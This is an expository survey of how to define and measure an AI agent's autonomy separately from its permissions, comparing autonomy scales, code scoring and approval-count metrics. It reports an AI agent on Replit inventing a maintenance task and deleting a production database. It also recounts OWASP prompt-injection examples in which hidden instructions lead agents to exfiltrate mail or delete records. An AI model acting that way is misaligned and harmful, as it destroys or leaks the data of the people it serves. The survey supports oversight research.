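# Measuring and Minimizing an AI Agent's Autonomy, as Distinct from Restricting Its Permissions

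## What autonomy is and how it differs from permission

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools in a loop to carry out a task. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides and acts without human direction or review. Its permissions are access rights, which determine what it is able or allowed to reach and do. Two agents with the same permission to delete records differ in autonomy if one asks its user before every deletion and the other never asks.

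Security engineers have been restricting permissions for decades and have settled terms for doing so, but the terms for autonomy are not yet settled. The main sources use the same two or three words for different things, so anyone who wants to measure autonomy needs to define those words first.

### How an agent works

Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text. A model alone cannot edit a file or send an email. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the software that has to surround it. They count a system as an agent only if it loops through planning how to make progress, acting with its tools, and observing the outcome. A tool is any software through which the model can act, such as a web search, a command line or a calendar.

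The harness is the software that runs the loop. It takes the model's output, carries out the action described, and feeds the result back as new input. (Reid and colleagues call the software that connects the model to particular tools and memory the scaffold, but here "harness" covers both.) The harness can also pause the loop, for example by holding a request to deploy new code until a person answers it. This pause is a review, a point at which a person can inspect, change or stop the work before it continues. An unreviewed run is the stretch between one review and the next, measured in steps or time.

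Reid and colleagues define autonomy as the degree to which the agent can decide on and execute actions independently. In their account, approval checkpoints in the harness govern it. The same model therefore has more autonomy in a harness that never pauses for approval than in one that pauses often, so autonomy is not a property of the model itself.

Capability, meaning how well an agent performs tasks, is easy to confuse with autonomy because people measure it on tasks that agents do alone. A well-known chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots the length of task that agents can complete "autonomously" with 80% success, where length is the time a human professional would need. The chart measures capability because it shows how long a task an agent could finish alone, which may be much longer than any task its users let it finish alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in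 *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish the two. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak agent can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They acknowledge that capability may influence autonomy, but they treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make without changing the agent's capability or environment.

Official guidance is sometimes less careful and builds high autonomy into the definition of an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), available on the Australian government's cyber security site, describes agents as systems that reason, plan and act "without requiring human intervention". An agent that has to wait for approval does not clearly fit that description.

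### One coding agent in two versions

In an invented example, a company runs a payment service, and one of the service's automated tests has started to fail. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent has fixed permissions to edit the repository (the store of the service's code), run tests, and deploy to production, which means replacing the code that handles real customers' payments. The company wants the fix deployed, so the job requires all three permissions.

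The asking version of this agent proposes an edit, waits for the developer to accept it before continuing, and asks again before deploying. The free-running version reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, edits again, and after 40 steps deploys the result without asking. Both versions have the same capability, because they use the same model, and the same access rights.

The two versions differ in when a person can catch a mistake, because the agent runs a few steps without review in the asking version and 40 in the free-running one. Suppose the agent misreads the failing test at step 3 and changes how the service rounds refunds. In the asking version, the developer sees the bad edit before anything builds on it. In the free-running version, 37 more steps follow, ending with a deployment, and the developer may first hear of the error from a customer.

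### The word "agency"

Feng and colleagues make the same distinction by comparing two agents that also differ in their tools. The first can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of calculations without supervision. The second has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. In their terms, the first agent has low agency and high autonomy, while the second has higher agency and lower autonomy.

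Autonomy here is the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and limiting an agent's tools restricts it. The agency that varies in Feng and colleagues' example is therefore close to what a security engineer would call permissions.

The contrast does show that the two can move in opposite directions, and that autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger, since an unsupervised calculator can do little harm however long it runs. For measurement, it matters that Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If a second AI in the invented payment service had asked for the fix and then approved every edit, the coding agent would have low autonomy by their definition even though no human ever saw the code. Its autonomy would be high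 by the definition at the head of this section, which counts only human direction and review. It also matters that nothing in the example forces the many-tooled agent to ask for feedback. An agent that tends to ask today could stop asking tomorrow with no change to its tools or harness.

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), distinguishes agency from autonomy slightly differently. It defines agency as the scope of actions that a system is "permitted and enabled to take", and autonomy as the degree to which the system decides and acts without human intervention. Agency in this sense doesn't require intention and is "fundamentally about capabilities and permissions". In AWS's example, an agent with high agency and low autonomy can perform many actions but needs a person's approval for each. AWS adds that the reverse can also occur.

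The matrix itself cannot represent either case, because it sorts agents into four scopes in which the two quantities rise together. Both are absent in the first scope, limited in the second, high in the third and full in the fourth. AWS illustrates the scopes with a calendar assistant. In the first, it only looks up free times. In the second, it proposes a meeting and sends the invitation once the user agrees. In the third, it books the best slot without asking for approval. In the fourth, it notices from a meeting summary that six people want to meet on Friday and books the meeting without any request. The assistant's access to the calendar hardly changes between the second and third scopes, but it no longer needs the user's approval.

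The invented coding agent has the same problem. The version that asks fits the scope with limited agency and the version that runs freely fits the scope with high agency, so the matrix shows an increase in what the agent is permitted to do even though its permissions haven't changed. AWS's definition of agency already partly mixes the two ideas, because it also covers how far a human "bounds" the agent's actions, and its example of full agency is a system that works out for itself how to reach a goal, which many readers would call autonomy. The definitions are useful, but the four scopes are a guide to which security controls to buy or build, and they cannot measure autonomy with permissions held constant.

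### Least privilege

The standard rule for permissions is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the usual way to enforce permissions. A developer or user writes a policy, and the kernel, the protected core of the operating system, enforces it, so the programs themselves don't have to be trusted. The paper's example is the file sandbox on Android phones, where the kernel refuses an app's request for another app's files whether or not the app is malicious.

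This rule is hard to apply to agents because much of their value comes from finding their own route to a goal, and a developer who cannot predict the route is tempted to grant every tool at the start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege at several levels. For the coding agent, this means checking which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has picked, which file or server the call names, how much of the output returns to the model, and whether a helper agent it starts inherits more authority than its subtask needs. Newer systems narrow these permissions while the agent runs. AgenTRIM, for example, filters the available tools again at each step.

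There is evidence that agents use surplus permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 LLM agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the 11 picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases even though a less privileged one would have been enough. This is a good reason to remove surplus permissions, but neither this finding nor the principle of least privilege helps determine how long an agent should run before someone checks its work. Once the job includes deployment, least privilege grants the same three permissions to both versions of the coding agent.

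### Excessive agency and least agency

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, lists excessive autonomy alongside excessive permissions as a source of risk in its 2025 list for LLM applications. The entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that result from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, regardless of what caused the model to malfunction. It traces these actions to one or more of three root causes. Excessive functionality means tools that do more than the job requires, such as a document reader that can also delete. Excessive permissions means overly broad access to other systems, such as a database login that can change records when the agent only needs to read them. Excessive autonomy means taking high-impact actions without independent verification or approval, such as deleting a user's documents without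 confirmation.

OWASP shows how the causes differ using the example of an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. A developer could prevent this by choosing a tool that can only read mail, which removes the excess functionality. The assistant could instead log in to the mail service with read-only rights, which removes the excess permissions. Or the user could review every draft and press "send" personally, which removes the excess autonomy. The first two remedies remove a capability or an access right from the assistant, so they count as restricting permissions in the broad sense used here. With the third, the assistant can still read mail and write drafts, but the user must review and send each one.

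Excessive agency has since moved from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's ranking, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. That edition, which OWASP (2026) presented in a September announcement, weighs expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose security company Zenity supports the project, said in the announcement that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. He therefore recommended containing "what a fooled agent can reach", which means restricting permissions. The ranking combines the three causes, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from autonomy.

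On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list of risks for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. Its leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they felt the earlier treatment of excessive agency did not go deep enough. The new list introduced a principle specifically for autonomy, called "least agency". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, this means granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The name is unfortunate, because Feng and colleagues would have to call the principle "least autonomy", and to a reader of AWS's definitions "least agency" would sound like another name for least privilege.

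OWASP appears to mean something more by "least agency" than least privilege. Its entry on tool misuse covers an agent that acts "within its authorized privileges" and still does damage, and Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) lists least agency and least privilege for tools as separate items among the remedies. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a tool that accepts the instruction to clean out old items and provide a summary. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, and the agent deletes them and emails the summary, with the affected data, to an outside address. The agent has permission to make each of these calls. Sotiropoulos also recounts a real incident on the coding platform Replit, where an agent invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. Either a review before the deletion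 or a login without the right to delete could have stopped it, and the incident alone does not show which limit was missing.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, uses "least autonomy" in yet another sense. He argues that least privilege falls short because agents can combine, approve and amplify permissions across systems. He defines a "blast radius" d(a,b) that measures how far apart two actions a and b lie in a company's hierarchy. It is based mainly on distance in a tree, where two actions are further apart the higher one must climb to find a branch that contains both. Parisel combines that distance with labels for confidentiality, integrity and control context. He then draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads or the two can exchange messages, and if the potential influence reaches a threshold θ set by policy.

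This theory describes how far the effects of permissions can spread once agents interact, which classical access control does not cover. It does not count human reviews. The two versions of the coding agent can take the same actions in the same places, so the distances between those actions are equal unless someone includes the approvals in the control-context labels.

### Approval as a conditional permission

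That last possibility raises a problem for every definition above that separates autonomy from permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classifies "explicit reauthorisation gates" for out-of-scope actions under least privilege. AWS lists human approval workflows next to role-based access control, an ordinary way of assigning permissions. OWASP allows the approval step to sit in a downstream system outside the LLM application, where it would work much like any other access check. If a required approval is itself a conditional permission, then the version of the coding agent that asks first had permission to deploy only if a person said yes, and the administrator's two identical printouts left out that condition. In that case, autonomy may not be a separate quantity.

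## Scales that rank autonomy by level

Whether a required approval is part of a permission depends partly on how one counts permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates the two. In its example, a trading agent has a standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. An order for $8,000 falls within that permission, but the system can still hold it until it passes a compliance check. Counted this way, both versions of the invented coding agent have the same standing permissions to edit, test and deploy, but they differ in how many of their requests wait for a person. This gives "the same permissions" a definite meaning, but it doesn't prove that autonomy is separate from permission, since one could still count the required approval as part of the permission.

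Under that meaning of autonomy, an agent's level on a scale should change when the human's part in the work changes and the agent's standing permissions and capability stay fixed. If the level doesn't change, or if a better model or an extra tool would raise it while the human did exactly the same thing, the scale measures something besides autonomy. Most current scales fail at least part of this fixed-permission test.

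### Early scales for machines

*INSYTE*, by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, traces levels of automation back to factory floors in the 1950s. The best-known early scale, which Sheridan and Verplank devised in the late 1970s for remotely controlled undersea robots, has ten levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) describes the first level as the human making and carrying out all decisions, and the tenth as the computer acting alone and informing the human only if it decides to. The levels are defined by the human's role, so the scale passes the test. The asking version of the coding agent belongs somewhere in the middle, and the free-running version belongs near the top, at a level that depends on whether it tells anyone about the deployment.

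In 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues assigned separate levels of automation to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This suits software agents fairly well. For example, both versions of the coding agent read and diagnose the code on their own, and they differ only when there is an edit to approve.

Many of the newer scales are modelled on the driving levels of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the six levels. The driver does everything at Level 0 and has help from one automated system at Level 1. At Level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must remain engaged. At Level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. Level 4 needs no driver under specific conditions,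 and Level 5 needs none under any. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the driver's duty and also requires more of the car. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 measures capability, because the driver has no duty left to change and a car moves up only by coping with more conditions.

ALFUS, a framework produced for the US standards agency NIST in 2005, avoids this problem by using three axes: independence from a human operator, complexity of the mission, and complexity of the environment. The two versions of the coding agent would score the same on both complexity axes but differently on independence from a human operator.

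### Ranking by the human's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues come close to running the fixed-permission test. They give one agent, with a fixed model, tools and environment, the same research task each time (a report on the use of generative AI) and vary only the user's role.

At the lowest level, the user is an operator and plans the whole job. The agent suggests search queries and summarises documents on request, and it acts on its suggestions only after the user approves them. As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and the agent then reads and summarises reports while the user does the data analysis. The user can take over the agent's share at any moment.

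From the third level on, the agent leads. At that level the user is a consultant, who gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks for them and can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take control or edit its output. At the next level the user is an approver, whom the agent doesn't ask for advice. The agent picks a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it, and otherwise contacts the user only about consequential actions or obstacles it can't get past, such as a login screen. At the top level the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

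This scale ranks its levels by how much control the user keeps, so it passes the test. The example doesn't keep permissions strictly fixed, though. At the approver level, the agent asks for login details and a key to an analysis tool, and a user who supplies them widens its access during the task. To keep permissions fixed, the user would have to provide the same credentials at the start in every version.

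The coding agent is hard to place on this scale. The free-running version is at the observer level only if the developer can't correct it while it runs. In the asking version, the developer approves or rejects every edit. This is an approver's job, but the approver in Feng and colleagues' example hears from the agent only occasionally. The roles rank kinds of involvement, not how often it occurs. They also describe the role the designer intended. Feng and colleagues worry about users who rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. A developer who clicks "accept" without reading has in effect turned the asking version into the free-running one, but the agent's level stays the same.

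Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set this scale beside several others in a compendium of ways to evaluate agents. One comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and has four levels:

- "human support", where the system recommends and only the human decides whether to act;
- "human-in-the-loop", where the system suggests an action and proceeds only if the human approves;
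- "human-on-the-loop", where it acts unless a human steps in to stop it;
- "human-out-of-the-loop", where it acts without human involvement.

The OECD scale separates an agent that waits for approval from one that proceeds unless someone objects, a distinction that Feng and colleagues' roles don't make cleanly. With the version of the coding agent that asks first, the developer is in the loop. With the version that runs freely, the developer is on the loop while watching and able to stop it, and out of the loop after leaving. Autonomy here means acting without human direction or review, so the level should change when the developer leaves. This means nobody can determine the level from the software alone.

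### Ranking by what the agent can do

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels to AI agents in general. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and call the person or group in charge the principal. An agent at A.0 can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it can do a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else. At A.2 it can do a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it can do most tasks but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others. At A.5 it is "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control".

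On this scale, the share of tasks the agent can do rises together with the principal's distance from the work. The invented coding agent can fix and deploy code but can't do everything, so on a literal reading it will never reach A.5, even if its owner removes every review. Suppose a far more capable agent could do everything, but its owner insists on approving each step. If "able to" refers to what the agent could do unaided, the agent is at A.5 despite this close supervision. If the level describes how the agent actually works, the agent belongs much lower, but the lower levels describe agents that can do less.

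The same ambiguity applies to the two versions of the coding agent. They use the same model and can do the same things alone, so a scale of capacity would give them the same level, perhaps A.4. A scale of conduct would put the version that asks at A.3, because it relies on the developer for critical decisions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly keep permissions out of their autonomy scale. A separate efficacy scale, from E.0 to E.5, combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reachable only through human intermediaries, or physical. A new tool should therefore raise an agent's efficacy without changing its autonomy. But they do not separate autonomy from capability. This may matter less for their purpose of helping regulators decide where oversight is needed, since regulators can use information about what an agent could do unsupervised.

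Other scales depend more on capability or permissions. Lassiter and Bent's compendium includes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that ranks the AI's role rather than the user's: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, and finally agent. The roles alone would pass the test, but Morris and colleagues expect systems to reach the higher ones as they become more capable. *Data Agents* (2026) fails the test more clearly. It ranks systems that work with databases from L0 to L5, again following the SAE levels. A system reaches L2 by gaining access to databases, code interpreters and outside services, which is a matter of permissions. It reaches L4 by becoming reliable enough to need no supervision, and L5 by inventing new methods. The scale has no obvious place for an unreliable agent that runs unsupervised, which is the kind of agent one would most want a scale of autonomy to identify.

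A scale by Mirsky can rank an agent higher when it acts less autonomously. As *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains, an L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks alone, while an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human. The paper describes agents that sent email, ran shell commands and managed files by themselves, but puts them at L2 because they couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners. An agent that learns to ask for help at the right moments therefore moves up, even though a human now directs more of its work. Knowing when to ask is valuable, but it is a capability rather than a degree of autonomy. Pauses that the harness imposes don't count towards this capability, so both versions of the coding agent get the same level.

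*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies 250,000 conversations with the Human Agency Scale of Shao and colleagues. The classification question is about how much control the human keeps, but the possible answers mostly describe how much the AI needs the human. At one end, the AI handles the task alone. Further along, it "requires human input to successfully complete the task", and at the far end it can't function without continuous human involvement. Going by this wording, an agent's level stays the same when a developer insists on approving work the agent could have finished alone, because the agent doesn't need the approval to complete the task.

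### An autonomy level inside an authorization system

Shajari's levels are part of a system that decides what a trading agent may do at a given moment. The system represents the agent's authority as a list of eleven components, among them permitted actions, resources, value limits, delegation rights, approval requirements and an autonomy level. Shajari defines the level independently of action permission. There are five levels:

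- A0: the agent only observes.
- A1: it analyses and recommends, but can't itself cause a consequential effect.
- A2: it takes consequential actions only after a human approves them, or after an equivalent external confirmation.
- A3: it takes them alone, within set bounds.
- A4: it can also delegate to subordinate agents.

The step from A2 to A3 meets the fixed-permission test, because the agent can place the same orders before and after and only the approval goes away. The version of the coding agent that asks first is at A2 and the version that runs freely is at A3, which is the clearest separation that any of these scales gives. Although the definition is independent of permission, the other three steps between levels are not. An agent at A0 or A1 can't place an order at all, whatever its list of permitted actions contains, and A4 adds the right to delegate, which is already a separate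 component of the agent's authority. The "equivalent external confirmation" at A2 is a further complication, because if another program can supply it, the agent can move down from A3 without any human doing more.

Shajari's sample policy lets the agent operate at up to level A3 and place orders of up to $30,000, but a person must approve orders above $20,000. If the evidence that the agent can safely trade alone no longer holds, the policy lowers the maximum level to A1, requires human approval and cuts the order limit to $1,000. Reducing autonomy and permissions together is sensible for safety, but it would make it hard to tell which reduction had prevented a loss. Shajari's tests use a simulated broker to check that the software applies such rules correctly, but they don't compare the harm done by agents at different levels.

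Two other recent schemes differ on whether being able to undo an action can make up for a missing approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ranks agents by how much accountability an organisation will accept for them. At its third level, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some means of mitigation. The version of the coding agent that asks for approval qualifies. The free-running version also qualifies if the company can roll back a deployment, even though rolling back the code wouldn't recover refunds that the payment service had already sent out. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, so an agent's autonomy depends only on whether a human must approve the action. This second treatment is better for measuring autonomy, because under the first an agent can stay at the same level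 after its approvals are removed.

The table places both versions on each scale that can take a coding agent, in some cases by analogy.

| Scale | What raises the level | Asking version | Free-running version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The computer decides more and reports less | Middle | Near the top |
| ALFUS, human-independence axis | Less dependence on an operator | Low | High |
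| Feng and colleagues | The user has fewer means of control | Approver, roughly | Observer, if nobody can send corrections |
| OECD | The human approves, then can only stop the action, then is absent | In the loop | On or out of the loop |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | More tasks, a more distant principal | A.3 or A.4 | A.4 |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI takes over the lead | Expert | Agent |
| *Data Agents* | More tools, reliability and invention, less supervision | L3 | L4, but only if reliable |
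| Mirsky | More skill, including knowing when to hand over | L2 | L2 |
| Human Agency Scale | The AI needs less help | Same as free-running | Same as asking |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | The organisation accepts more accountability | Third | Third if reversible, otherwise fourth |
| Shajari | Effects, then no approval, then delegation | A2 | A3 |

### One number for a whole agent

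Even a scale that passes the test ranks agents without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose the company in the invented example, as a compromise, lets the agent edit freely for 39 steps and has it ask only before it deploys. If deployment is the only action that counts as consequential, this version is at A2, the same level as the one that asks about every edit. But it runs for 39 steps without review instead of a few, so it could build dozens of steps on an early mistake before the developer saw it. The A2 label doesn't record this difference, and the scale has no unit for measuring how much autonomy the move from A3 to A2 removed.

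The compromise version is also at two levels at once, because it edits alone but deploys with approval. So is Shajari's trading agent, which places a $15,000 order by itself but waits for a person before placing one for $25,000. Giving such an agent a single level requires either choosing one of its actions to represent the rest or averaging the levels, and averaging ranks makes no sense.

Porter and colleagues reject the single hierarchy. They argue that it groups separate characteristics arbitrarily, so many possible systems fit no level. Carmakers already use "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because of regulatory uncertainty over where Level 3 begins. The same level can also mean different things in different sectors. A Level 3 car has a human ready to take over, but a Level 3 ship in one maritime scheme does not. During debates on a British bill on automated vehicles, a minister told Parliament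 that "the SAE levels lack the precision needed for technical standards". A low level can also mislead people about risk, because a system at "just" Level 1 or 2 may work in a fast-changing environment that makes it hard to control.

Porter and colleagues' alternative rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and plots the scores on a radar chart. Two of the dimensions, independence from intervention and independence from oversight, concern human control. The oversight scale runs from continuous monitoring at 0, through an assessment after each mission at 3, to an audit only after accidents at 5. Porter and colleagues separate the two dimensions because a system may need little intervention but still require frequent monitoring, for instance by law, and they criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for merging them.

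The oversight dimension does well on the fixed-permission test because its levels depend on when people look at the work. The asking version of the coding agent would score about 1, for regular checks during operation, and the free-running version would score 3 if the developer inspects each finished fix. The intervention dimension does less well because its levels describe how much intervention a system "requires" to function, and the asking version would function well without any.

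Eight dimensions with six levels each allow about 1.7 million combinations, which is a lot for a classification meant to be used in conversation. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the framework in two rounds. In the first, 57% found the process manageable (rating it anywhere from "easy" to "some effort"), and after revisions everyone in the second round did. These results show that the worksheet is usable, but not whether two people would give the same system the same ratings.

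The case for a single scale is that people need a short way to describe autonomy. Even Porter and colleagues grant that levels of autonomy have helped different groups compare systems and plan their development, and some US states have written the SAE levels into law despite their vagueness. Others are also starting to adopt Feng and colleagues' roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to rate the risk of agents that companies build internally, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adapts them for regulated settings. A coarse level can still help evaluators decide what to examine. Feng and colleagues suggest concentrating on how an agent plans over long stretches when its user is an approver or observer, and on when and how it asks for feedback when its user is a collaborator or consultant.

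This defence works only if everyone is using the same scale. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the human's role, while Morris and colleagues use it for the AI's. An agent at Shajari's A2 may act once a human has approved, but one at the second level of *Separating Capability from Permission*, also labelled A2, may only recommend. A company that tells an auditor its coding agent runs "at level 2" therefore conveys very little. Saying "it edits alone and asks before it deploys" is nearly as short and can't be confused with another scale.

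## Measuring autonomy from code, tests and records of use

A description such as "it edits alone and asks before it deploys" shows when one agent stops to ask a person. Comparing many agents, or one agent before and after a change, requires numbers. Researchers have tried to measure autonomy by reading agents' code, testing agents with a person available to help, and analysing logs of real use.

### Scoring the code

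An agent's harness pauses for approval only if someone has programmed it to, so its code should show how often a person is asked for approval. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications by reading their code without running them. All ten were built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They chose five from among the most popular on GitHub and five for their significance.

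Each application got a lower, middle or higher mark for autonomy on five attributes:

- Actions: the agent can only converse, can use preset tools, or can run any code it writes.
- Environment: the agent works under tight limits, inside a Docker container (a sealed-off space that protects the host machine), or with open access to the machine and the internet.
- Orchestration: the agents in the system interact in a fixed order, flexibly up to a set number of rounds, or without limit.
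- Human-in-the-loop: the agents always consult the user, consult the user about when to stop, or never consult the user.
- Observability: the user gets a dashboard or explanations, the system only keeps logs, or it keeps none.

Scoring mostly means looking for particular settings. For example, an application that sets AutoGen's "human_input_mode" to "never" gets the higher mark for human-in-the-loop. This takes few resources, and it can't cause an accident because the application doesn't run.

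Three researchers scored the applications, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that occur by chance. Kappa is (P − E) / (1 − E), where P is the share of rater pairs that gave an application the same mark, and E is the share that would match if the raters gave out marks at random in the same overall proportions. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.64 overall, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. By attribute, it was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human-in-the-loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

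The kappa of 0.30 for actions probably makes the raters' agreement look worse than it was. In the final consensus, eight of the ten applications had the higher mark for actions and two had the middle one. If the individual raters used the marks in those proportions, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that they actually agreed about 78% of the time. The marks for orchestration were more varied, so the same calculation gives 38% agreement by chance and about 80% actual agreement. The raters may therefore have agreed almost as often about actions as about orchestration. They did have some trouble rating actions, because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which AutoGen's settings don't reveal.

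A bigger problem for measuring autonomy is that two of the five attributes, actions and environment, are permissions. Cihon and colleagues include them, under the heading "impact", because they want to assess risk. They don't add up the marks, but giving one point for a lower mark, two for a middle one and three for a higher one shows how much the permissions matter.

| Application | Actions and environment (2–6) | Three oversight attributes (3–9) | All five (5–15) |
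|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Sibyl System | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Letta | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Langflow | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-Academic | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Composio | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| h2oGPT | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Dream Team | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| AutoTx | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| GraphRag_Ollama | 3 | 4 | 7 |

AutoTx and Composio both total 11 across all five attributes. On oversight alone, AutoTx scores 7, which puts it in the top group, and Composio scores 5. GPT-Academic scores higher than AutoTx overall but lower on oversight. A developer who moved Composio into a Docker container would lower its total by one point without giving anyone more control over what it does.

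The two versions of the invented coding agent would score the same on actions and environment but differ by two points on human-in-the-loop, because one always consults the developer and the other never does. Of the five attributes, only human-in-the-loop is directly about review. Logs, for instance, help someone find out later what the agent did, but they don't make the agent wait while that person checks.

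Human-in-the-loop is also hard to judge from the setting in the code alone. An agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An application can also include one agent that talks to the user and several others that never do. Cihon and colleagues describe both Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama this way, yet Dream Team has the higher mark for human-in-the-loop. AutoGen Studio and Composio are platforms on which users build agents, so their scores don't describe any particular agent.

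Three marks are also too coarse to show how often an agent stops for approval. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. The number of steps the agent takes between approvals would also help, but counting them requires running the agent.

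### Tests with a person on standby

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first check but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent works through benchmark tasks while a user (a person or another AI) stands by.

The testers first choose a threshold T, such as a minimum share of tasks completed. In the first round the agent gets no help, and if it reaches T it is placed at the top level, where the user is only an observer. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its proposals in the second round. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice in the third round, shares the work in the fourth, and directs it in the fifth. The user logs every kind of help given, and the log from the round in which the agent reaches T determines its level. An agent at the lowest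 level takes five rounds to place, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the testers expect the agent to be and moving up or down as needed.

The proposal doesn't say whether testers should keep the approval steps in the harness, and the result for the invented coding agent depends on this. If they keep the steps, the asking version gets stuck at its first edit because nobody answers, and it fails the first round. It passes once the user can approve, so it is placed at the approver level, while the free-running version passes alone. If the testers take "without user involvement" to mean removing the approval steps, both versions pass alone and get the same level.

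The assisted evaluation gives a misleading result for a weak agent. Suppose an agent's harness never requests human input and its owner leaves it running overnight, but it completes enough tasks only when a person plans the work. The evaluation would give it a low level of autonomy, although in practice nobody supervises it. If the owner then switched to a better model, its level would rise to the highest with no change in supervision. The level also depends on the choice of T, the required completion rate. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone and 85% with approvals is at the observer level if T is 70% and at the approver level if T is 85%.

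So the test mostly measures capability. Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", but their procedure looks for the least help with which the agent succeeds. These can differ, since an agent may request help it doesn't need or fail to request help it does. The result is still useful alongside a description of the harness, because the two together can reveal a problem that neither would reveal alone, such as an agent that needs an approver to do its job properly but has only an observer.

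Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, separate the two quantities more successfully. They study agents that might read malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page. A security policy checks each tool call, and a person must approve any call that the policy can't clear. They count the calls that need approval in each task and report TCR@k, the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals.

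The share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals is an ordinary measure of capability when k has no limit. When k is zero, it is the share of tasks the agent completes without anyone's approval. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 tasks with unlimited approvals, but with no approvals one completes 80 and the other 20. They are equally capable, but the first can do far more alone under that approval policy.

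Kolluri and colleagues' second measure, "HITL load" (for "human in the loop"), is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks. It is easy to misread, because an agent that fails more tasks can have a lower load. Both measures depend on the policy, so a looser one would make the same agent look more autonomous. This is reasonable, since fewer of its actions would wait for a person. No real people took part in the approvals; they counted those the policy would require and assumed that a person would grant each one.

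### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of real interactions with the company's Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, its coding agent, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. The rest came from its public API, which customers use to run their own software on Claude. The API data covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could analyse only single tool calls there because it has no reliable way to link them into sessions.

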